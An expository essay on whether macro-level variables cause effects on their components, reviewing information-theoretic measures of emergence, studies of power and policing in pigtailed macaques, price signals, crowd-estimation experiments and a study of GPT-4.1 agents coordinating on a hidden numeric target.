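By this criterion, a system of two bits and one simple rule has a full bit of downward causation. But it is unclear whether the macro-variable acts on the first bit or the two bits jointly act on that bit.

Intervening on the bits doesn't settle whether $V$ has any influence beyond their joint effect. If an experimenter flips both bits, $V$ and the result stay the same. If she flips only one, both change. $V$ is all that matters about the present state, which meets Woodward's condition for a macro-variable to count as a cause. But the rule takes only the two bits as inputs, and we can predict exactly the same results by saying that the bits act jointly. If we subtract the information the bits give together, rather than what each gives alone, $V$ adds nothing.

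The criterion therefore detects influence that cannot be divided among single components. This influence is a real property of a system, and a researcher who recorded one neuron at a time would miss it. Calling it downward causation adds the claim that the whole causes the effect, but the bits can be explained without that claim.

A low score means even less than a high one. Suppose ten birds always fly in the same direction, left or right, and keep to it. The flock's direction reveals 1 bit about the next direction of any bird, but so does each of the ten birds. The criterion subtracts the same bit ten times and gives

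$$\Delta_j = 1 - 10 = -9.$$

Rosas and colleagues present the criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a negative score is inconclusive. This limits the criterion's use for real starlings, whose headings are nearly the same.

Their case studies mostly use a related test for emergence in general, which replaces the component's next state with that of the macro-variable. In the Game of Life, the type of moving or stable pattern present before and after a collision passed the test. The centre of a simulated flock also passed, but only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was neither too weak nor too strong. So did an estimate of a monkey's wrist position, calculated from recordings by electrodes on its brain. These results show that some natural macro-variables predict their own future better than the separate contributions of the components would suggest, but they don't show that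 the wrist's position acts on the neurons used to estimate it.

The test also shares a weakness with all measures that rely on observed frequencies. Hoel gives the example of a ring of gates that each copy the one before. The mutual information between one step and the next is zero if the ring always starts in the same state and high if it starts in a random state, even though the gates work the same way in both cases.

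### Levels that predict themselves

Another approach asks if a macro-variable is *autonomous*, meaning that its future depends on its own past and not on any further details below. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a macro-variable $V$ *dynamically independent* if

$$T_{X\to V} = 0,$$

where $X$ is the entire micro-state. Someone who knows the macro-variable's past would then learn nothing more about its future from a complete record of the components. This is transfer entropy again, but it runs from all the components at once, which avoids the lopsided comparison between one component and the whole.

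The solid blocks of cellular automaton rule 146 follow a rule of their own. Similarly, in a flock whose birds all steer by its average, the next average depends only on the present one and on new random errors.

Whether a macro-variable is autonomous can depend on how much of its past the observer remembers. Suppose a machine cycles from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$, and a light is on only at $c$. An observer who knows only the light's present state cannot tell $a$ from $b$ when it is off, so looking inside the machine would provide an additional 0.67 bits about the light's next state, averaged over the cycle. An observer who also remembers the light's previous state can predict the next one perfectly, so looking inside would add no information.

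*Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) develops the idea by analogy with computers. A programmer can predict what a program will do next without knowing the voltages in the chip. The paper calls a macro-level *closed* if its own past predicts and explains its future as well as the complete micro-state would.

Closure is a good test of whether a level should have its own theory, but it doesn't show that the level influences the ones below it. The average age of the passengers in a lift is perfectly predictable from its own past until somebody gets in or out, yet it has no effect on any passenger. A quantity that never changes is also trivially closed.

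Hoel objects that closure identifies valid summaries without showing that they contribute anything. In one of his examples, each of eight states is always followed by itself. Merging them into two groups of four gives a perfectly closed macro-level, but the causes become no more reliable, because the original states were already completely reliable. The objection is fair if the goal is to rank causes, but it matters less to an observer with little memory, who can predict the next group by storing one bit instead of the three needed to track the exact state.

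### Measuring from inside

| Measure | What it needs | What it shows about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Recordings of two variables | Which one helps to predict the other |
| Effective information and its revised version | The power to set every state, or full knowledge of the rules | Nothing about influence between levels |
| The criterion of Rosas and colleagues | Recordings of the macro-variable and every component | Whether a macro-variable reveals more about a component's future than the components do one by one |
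| Dynamical independence and closure | Recordings of the macro-variable and the entire micro-state | Whether the components add anything to predictions of the macro-variable |

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first using interventions to find out which variables affect which, then using transfer entropy to see how information moves among them. This is good advice for a scientist with a simulation, but an observer inside the system has fewer options.

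Transfer entropy is the measure most accessible to an observer inside the system. A component that can track a macro-variable, for instance by averaging its state with those of its neighbours, can compare the macro-variable's record with its own, but the records must be long. Lizier and Prokopenko used the last 16 states of each cell, one state of a neighbour and the cell's next state, which gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible combinations. An observer would have to see the common ones many times to estimate their frequencies, and the system would have to follow the same rules throughout.

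No component can measure the effective information of the whole system it belongs to by experiment. Even in a small system, the experiment requires setting every component, including those that hold the observer's record of earlier trials, so each trial would erase the results. Large systems also have too many states to try, about $10^{30}$ for a system of 100 bits. An observer can experiment only on a part of the system that leaves out its own memory. Hoel makes a similar point about the universe, where there is nobody outside to intervene. An observer that knew all the rules could calculate the effective information without experimenting, if it had enough memory and time.

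An observer can establish that a macro-variable is autonomous only by showing that information about any individual component would fail to improve predictions of that variable. An observer that is itself a component and sees only its neighbours can show this only for those neighbours.

The criterion of Rosas and colleagues is the most misleading from inside, because an observer that overlooks some components will subtract too little. Suppose a cell always copies what one distant cell did a moment earlier. The distant cell and one nearby cell switch on and off at random, and the observer knows how many of the two are on, perhaps from the concentration of a chemical. This number gives half a bit of information about the copying cell's next state. If the observer can see only the nearby cell, which carries no information about that state, it calculates half a bit of downward causation. If it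 could also see the distant cell, it would subtract a full bit, and the score would fall to minus one half. An observer that can't see the distant cell therefore mistakes that cell's influence for an influence of the whole.

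## When components sense the whole and respond to it

The case for saying that a whole influences its components is stronger when they track a macro-variable and act on what they find. Bacteria may track their population density in this way by responding to the concentration of a signalling molecule. Such components can sense the whole, but they act on their own estimates, which can be wrong.

### How macaques learn who is powerful

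*Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) describes such estimates in a captive group of pigtailed macaques. When two monkeys fight, the result depends partly on lasting differences, such as body size and number of allies, and partly on passing ones, such as tiredness. Once a monkey has lost to another often enough, it begins to bare its teeth silently at the winner when they meet in peace. The display amounts to an agreement to give way in future. The two then fight less often, which leaves fewer chances for the relationship to reverse.

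Over four months, Flack saw 761 pairs of monkeys fight and counted 292 changes in outcome between a pair's consecutive fights. In the 704 pairs that exchanged the peaceful signal, its direction reversed only twice. A monkey can therefore predict the outcome of its next fight better from one signal than from one past fight. Flack says the signals change about 165 times more slowly than the outcomes of fights, although these counts give a factor of about 135. She describes the four months as a stable period, meaning that no reversal changed any animal's standing in the group. The factor might be much smaller in a more turbulent period.

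A monkey's standing depends on more than one opponent, because fights often draw in others. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), in *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, define the power of monkey $i$ as

$$P_i = T_i\,H_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the number of peaceful signals it receives and $H_i$ is the Shannon entropy of their distribution among the senders. With entropy in bits, a monkey that received 40 signals from a single groupmate would score 0, while one that received five from each of eight groupmates would score $40 \times 3 = 120$. Power is thus a measure of how widely the group agrees that an animal can win fights. In this group, the scores ranged from 0 to about 1,100, with an average of 81.

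The formula is the researchers' coarse-graining, and the monkeys don't necessarily use it. But each monkey sees the signals it receives, so it has the information to estimate its own power without watching the whole group. Flack thinks the monkeys do this and also have a rough idea of how they compare with others, but she doesn't know how they work it out. She stresses that a slow variable can affect the animals only if they can detect it.

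Flack (2017) generalizes this in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*. Components coarse-grain their own history, which smooths out noise and saves memory. They can adjust their behaviour to the resulting macro-variable if it changes slowly compared with the behaviour that produces it and with the time needed to estimate it. For Flack, this adjustment distinguishes downward causation from simple feedback.

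She distinguishes a weak form of downward causation, *apparent*, from a strong form, *effective*. In the strong form, nearly all components use estimates of the macro-variable and largely agree on them, and the macro-variable predicts the system's future and persists through small disturbances. The components need not agree on how to respond. For example, a weak monkey and a strong one may agree on who is powerful but act on it very differently.

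The weak form requires only that a few components adjust to their estimates, even if those estimates are wrong. This requirement seems too loose. If a monkey's estimate of its power had no connection with what the others think of it, changing their opinion would not change its behaviour, so it would be odd to say that their opinion had influenced it.

### Removing the peacekeepers

Some of the macaques *police* the group, meaning they step into other animals' fights without taking sides, for example by standing between the opponents or threatening both. Flack and her colleagues recorded 447 such interventions in 156 hours. Of these, 189 ended or calmed the fight, and only 37 provoked aggression against the intervener. The three highest-ranking males and the highest-ranking female made 138 of the 189 successful interventions. These four could intervene at little risk because hardly any monkey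 would challenge them.

In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) tested what the group would be like without most of this policing. The group had 84 members, 48 of them adults or subadults. About once every two weeks for 20 weeks, on a random day, the team confined the three males indoors for ten hours. The males could still hear and partly see the others, but had little physical contact with them. The team watched the rest of the group for 78 hours on these days and 156 hours on ordinary days.

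Without the males, the remaining adults and subadults attacked more often and more fiercely when they joined other monkeys' fights. They also bit more. The average animal made friendly contact after 17% of its conflicts, down from 25%, and the monkeys groomed and played less.

However, the rate of conflict barely changed. The team saw 1,111 conflicts in the ordinary hours and 570 in the removal hours, or 7.1 and 7.3 per hour. The number of hostile pairs rose from 15.4 to 17.0 per hour, so each conflict drew in slightly more animals. Three monkeys were missing from the second count, which may hide part of the increase. The main change was in how conflicts spread and how they ended.

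Low-ranking monkeys challenged their superiors less after the males were removed. This suggests that the monkeys weren't fighting over the vacant ranks, which should have led to more such challenges. No other monkeys took over the policing. Permanently removing a sick, low-ranking female did no comparable harm, although one small female is a poor comparison for three large males.

Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same experiment to study who groomed, played with and sat near whom. Removing three males changes these networks even if no other monkey behaves differently, because every monkey that groomed them loses a partner. The team therefore deleted the males from the records of ordinary days and compared those networks with the ones from days when the males were absent. Any remaining difference had to come from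 the other monkeys' behaviour.

On the days of real absence, the others had significantly fewer grooming and play partners, but the number of monkeys they sat in contact with did not change significantly. Monkeys that sat near each other were more likely to have neighbours in common, a sign of cliques, but the grooming and play networks did not become significantly more cliquish.

All of this evidence comes from one group. The statistical tests also treat the 45 remaining adults and subadults as separate cases, although every fight involves at least two monkeys, so the results are less certain than they appear. Later work on other species is broadly consistent with these results but does not repeat the experiment. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, cites a finding by McCowan and colleagues that more fragmented networks were associated with more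 aggression and a higher risk of violent overthrow. *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns* reports experiments on monk parakeets in 2021 and 2022, in which the effect of a disturbance on the group's pattern of aggression depended on the type of disturbance and the rank of the manipulated bird.

### An explanation without levels

Flack and colleagues conclude that the macaques' social organisation is "not an epiphenomenon but a causal structure". The removal experiment supports this only in part, because it cannot separate the effects of two changes. Confining the three males removed the top of the distribution of power, and it also took away three large animals that break up fights.

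A sceptic can describe all of this in terms of individual monkeys. A male remembers that many others have bared their teeth at him, so he expects no trouble and walks into a fight. The two fighters remember losing to him, so they stop. On this account, each step is one animal affecting another, and the distribution of power itself never acts on anyone. Flack agrees that the components are "doing the work" and leaves open whether her account meets strict definitions of causation. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports a similar doubt from Yurchenko, who suggests that supposed cross-level causes may really be reasons or explanations.

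Power could still be a cause in Woodward's sense if changing a monkey's power had the same effect on its behaviour however the change came about. Suppose two monkeys had the same power score, but one received a few signals from each of many groupmates and the other received many signals from each of a few. If they were equally willing to step into a fight, their willingness would depend on the score rather than on who signalled to whom. Nobody seems to have tested this.

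It would also help to separate a monkey's estimate of the group's opinion of him from the opinion itself. Suppose an experimenter could trick a weak male into thinking that the others feared him. If he walked into a fight and got bitten, his estimate would explain why he walked in, and the group's real opinion would explain the bite. The group's opinion thus affects a monkey both through what he expects and through what the others do to him. Flack's account of downward causation covers only his expectation.

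In the macaque data, expectations seem to matter a good deal. The peacekeeping males intervened successfully in fewer than 20% of fights, yet removing them changed grooming and play between animals that weren't fighting. The team suggests that their presence alone changes how willing the others are to interact. But more time spent recovering from fights could have the same effect.

### Prices

A macaque has to work out its power from scattered signals, but traders in a market can read the price. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that being able to read prices makes a market economy possible, because the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. One person knows that a ship is sailing half empty, another knows that a machine is standing idle, and much of this knowledge would be out of date before it reached a planner.

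In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin or switch to substitutes. They do not need to know which event occurred, because the right response is the same for both. The price is a macro-variable that leaves out details that buyers do not need.

The present price leaves out too much for some other decisions. Someone thinking of opening a new mine wants to know whether the shortage will last ten years or could end next month if a mine closed by a strike reopens. She can't learn that from the price alone. So whether a trader is blind to the whole depends on what she has to decide.

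Prices fit only part of Flack's account. She gives share price as an example of a macro-variable that depends only loosely on an underlying fact, the firm's value, and partly on the traders' own behaviour. But share prices often lack the slowness she thinks components need. Other social variables also differ in how they change over time. *Institutional dynamics and learning networks* contrasts the gradual adoption of seat belts with attitudes to same-sex marriage, which were stable for a long time and then shifted suddenly, and with support for the death penalty, which rises and falls repeatedly.

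When people respond to a macro-variable, the regularities in which it takes part can break down. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 against the models that governments were using to plan policy. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect. If inflation has varied around 2% for years and people expect 2%, the records will show that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that trusts the records may aim for 6% inflation in order to bring unemployment down to 3%. At first it succeeds. But once people expect 6%, the term in brackets is zero, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

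The records were accurate, but the regularity in them held only while people's expectations stayed the same, and the policy changed those expectations. A government that knew how people form expectations could allow for this, just as a pollster can publish a forecast that allows for voters' reactions. A scientist looking for autonomous levels can learn from the *Lucas critique* that a macro-variable may follow a simple rule for decades and stop following it when someone uses the rule.

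### Does order need blindness?

In *Local Causality and Invisible Consequences*, Peterlein suggests that global order may require components that are blind to their effect on the whole, and may collapse once they become aware of it. Macaque behavior is some evidence against this, since a group is more peaceful when animals with a good idea of their own power act on that knowledge. Peterlein's two examples, markets and ants, need a closer look.

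The best argument on his side is a model that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980. Traders can pay a cost $c$ for information about the future return on a share, or infer what they can from the price. When information is costly, a perfectly revealing price cannot last. If the price revealed everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and the information would be worth paying for again. Grossman and Stiglitz found a stable outcome only when something random, such as a fluctuating supply of shares, stops uninformed traders from inferring the information exactly from the price.

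The model also gives the amount of blindness the market needs. When some traders buy the information and others don't, the two groups must be equally well off, which requires

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{return}\mid\text{price})}{\text{Var}(\text{return}\mid\text{information})} = e^{2ac},$$

where $a$ measures the traders' aversion to risk. If $ac$ is 0.05, those who see only the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who paid. If the information costs half as much, the gap falls to about 5%. Order in this market does need some ignorance, but only enough to repay the cost of research, and cheap information makes the necessary amount very small.

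Peterlein's own claim is about traders who know the effect of their trades. The economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model includes a trader with inside information who knows exactly how much each purchase will raise the price. He buys less as a result, but the market still forms a price. In the version with one round of trading, the price removes half of the other participants' uncertainty about the asset's value. The model also requires some people who trade for reasons unrelated to that value. It shows that knowing one's own effect on a price doesn't prevent the price from forming, although only one trader in the model has this knowledge.

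The ant example is also weak support for his view. He thinks a colony can adapt because its ants don't know the best path, but the ants that Goss and colleagues studied usually failed to switch when a shorter branch opened late. Ants that kept track of both branches could have switched.

### Crowds that see their own estimates

Experiments on human crowds test the claim more directly. When many people guess a number independently, their errors partly cancel, and the average is often more accurate than most of the guesses. This might fail if people can see what the others think.

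Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. The students answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, guessing five times for each and earning money for accuracy. Between guesses, they saw nothing, the group's average guess, or every individual guess, depending on the condition. Seeing the others' guesses made the students more confident and their own guesses more alike, but it did not make the group as a whole more accurate.

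Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a better result in a 2017 online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants worked in groups of 40 and guessed three times for each question. In the *decentralised* groups, each person saw the average guess of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections. Guesses again became more alike, but this time the group's average moved closer to the truth. In the *centralised* groups, one person had far more influence than the others, and the average moved towards that person's guess. This made the average more or less accurate depending on where that guess lay.

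A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the true number is 100 and five people guess 95, 105, 140, 150 and 160, so that the average is 130. They all see this average and revise their guesses:

| | Revised guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to 130 | 112.5, 117.5, 135, 140, 145 | 130 |
| The two best guessers move a tenth of the way, the others halfway | 98.5, 107.5, 135, 140, 145 | 125.2 |

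If everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the group's average, the guesses become more alike but their average doesn't change, much as Lorenz and colleagues found. The average moves towards the truth if people who know more are also more stubborn, and Becker and colleagues found this link between accuracy and stubbornness in their data.

It is less clear why the link mattered in one experiment and not the other. The network can't be the whole explanation, because nobody was central in the Zurich groups that saw only an average. Those groups were much smaller, and there were only twelve of them, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. The two teams also measured accuracy differently. Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the guesses, which reduces the weight of very high ones.

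Neither experiment supports the idea that order collapses when people learn about the whole. In Zurich, the information reduced diversity without making the average more accurate. In the online study, the information helped, but each person saw only four others and so could not see most of the group. The example suggests that seeing the entire group could help in the same way, provided that people who know more give less weight to what they see.

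### Ten language models and one bit

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied components that receive the same very coarse information about the whole. Each group had ten copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

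This game can be impossible for identical agents to win. Suppose ten agents have a target of 304. If they all propose 30, the total of 300 is too low, and if they all propose 31, the total of 310 is too high. Ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can only alternate between too low and too high. To win, some agents have to act differently from the rest, such as six proposing 30 and four proposing 31. The identical nodes on a ring had a similar problem, but a language model's output can be partly random, which allows identical agents to make different proposals. In 7,150 preliminary runs, more randomness improved the odds of winning, while each extra agent reduced them by about 8%.

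Riedl then ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In one, the agents received only the rules. In another, each agent also received an invented personality, with a name, an occupation and values. In the last, each agent received a personality and also an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The success rates did not differ significantly.

The agents did coordinate differently across conditions. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. They did no better than chance in the first two conditions, but clearly better when agents were instructed to think about others. However, three agents' guesses were hardly more informative than those of the most predictive two, so the agents seem to coordinate by aligning in pairs. Since they cannot observe one another, Riedl attributes this alignment to the agents all responding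 to the same feedback.

He also applied the criterion of Rosas and colleagues, with the group's error as the macro-variable. The evidence for emergence was strong when he pooled the groups, and it appeared in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance would normally produce, so the result provides little evidence about any particular group.

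There is only limited evidence that better coordination helps a group win. Groups did better when their agents provided both overlapping and complementary information, but neither kind predicted success by itself. The estimated benefit of the instruction through complementary information just missed statistical significance. Riedl acknowledges that he used only one task and that such quantities are hard to estimate from short games. Among the other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 did about as well as GPT-4.1, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop going back and forth, and Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others would do.

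The agents had the same access to the whole in all three conditions, so the study shows that components can use the same information differently, but it doesn't test whether more information would help. In this game, how agents can use the information seems to depend on what else they know. Suppose the total is 300, the target is 304, and the feedback now gives the exact error, "4 too low". If each agent adds 4, the total becomes 340, which is 36 too high. If each then subtracts 36, it becomes −20. Every correction makes the error nine times larger, because ten agents each correct all of it. But if they also knew there were ten of them, each could add 1 with a probability of 0.4. The total would then be exactly right about one time in four, and rarely off by more than three.
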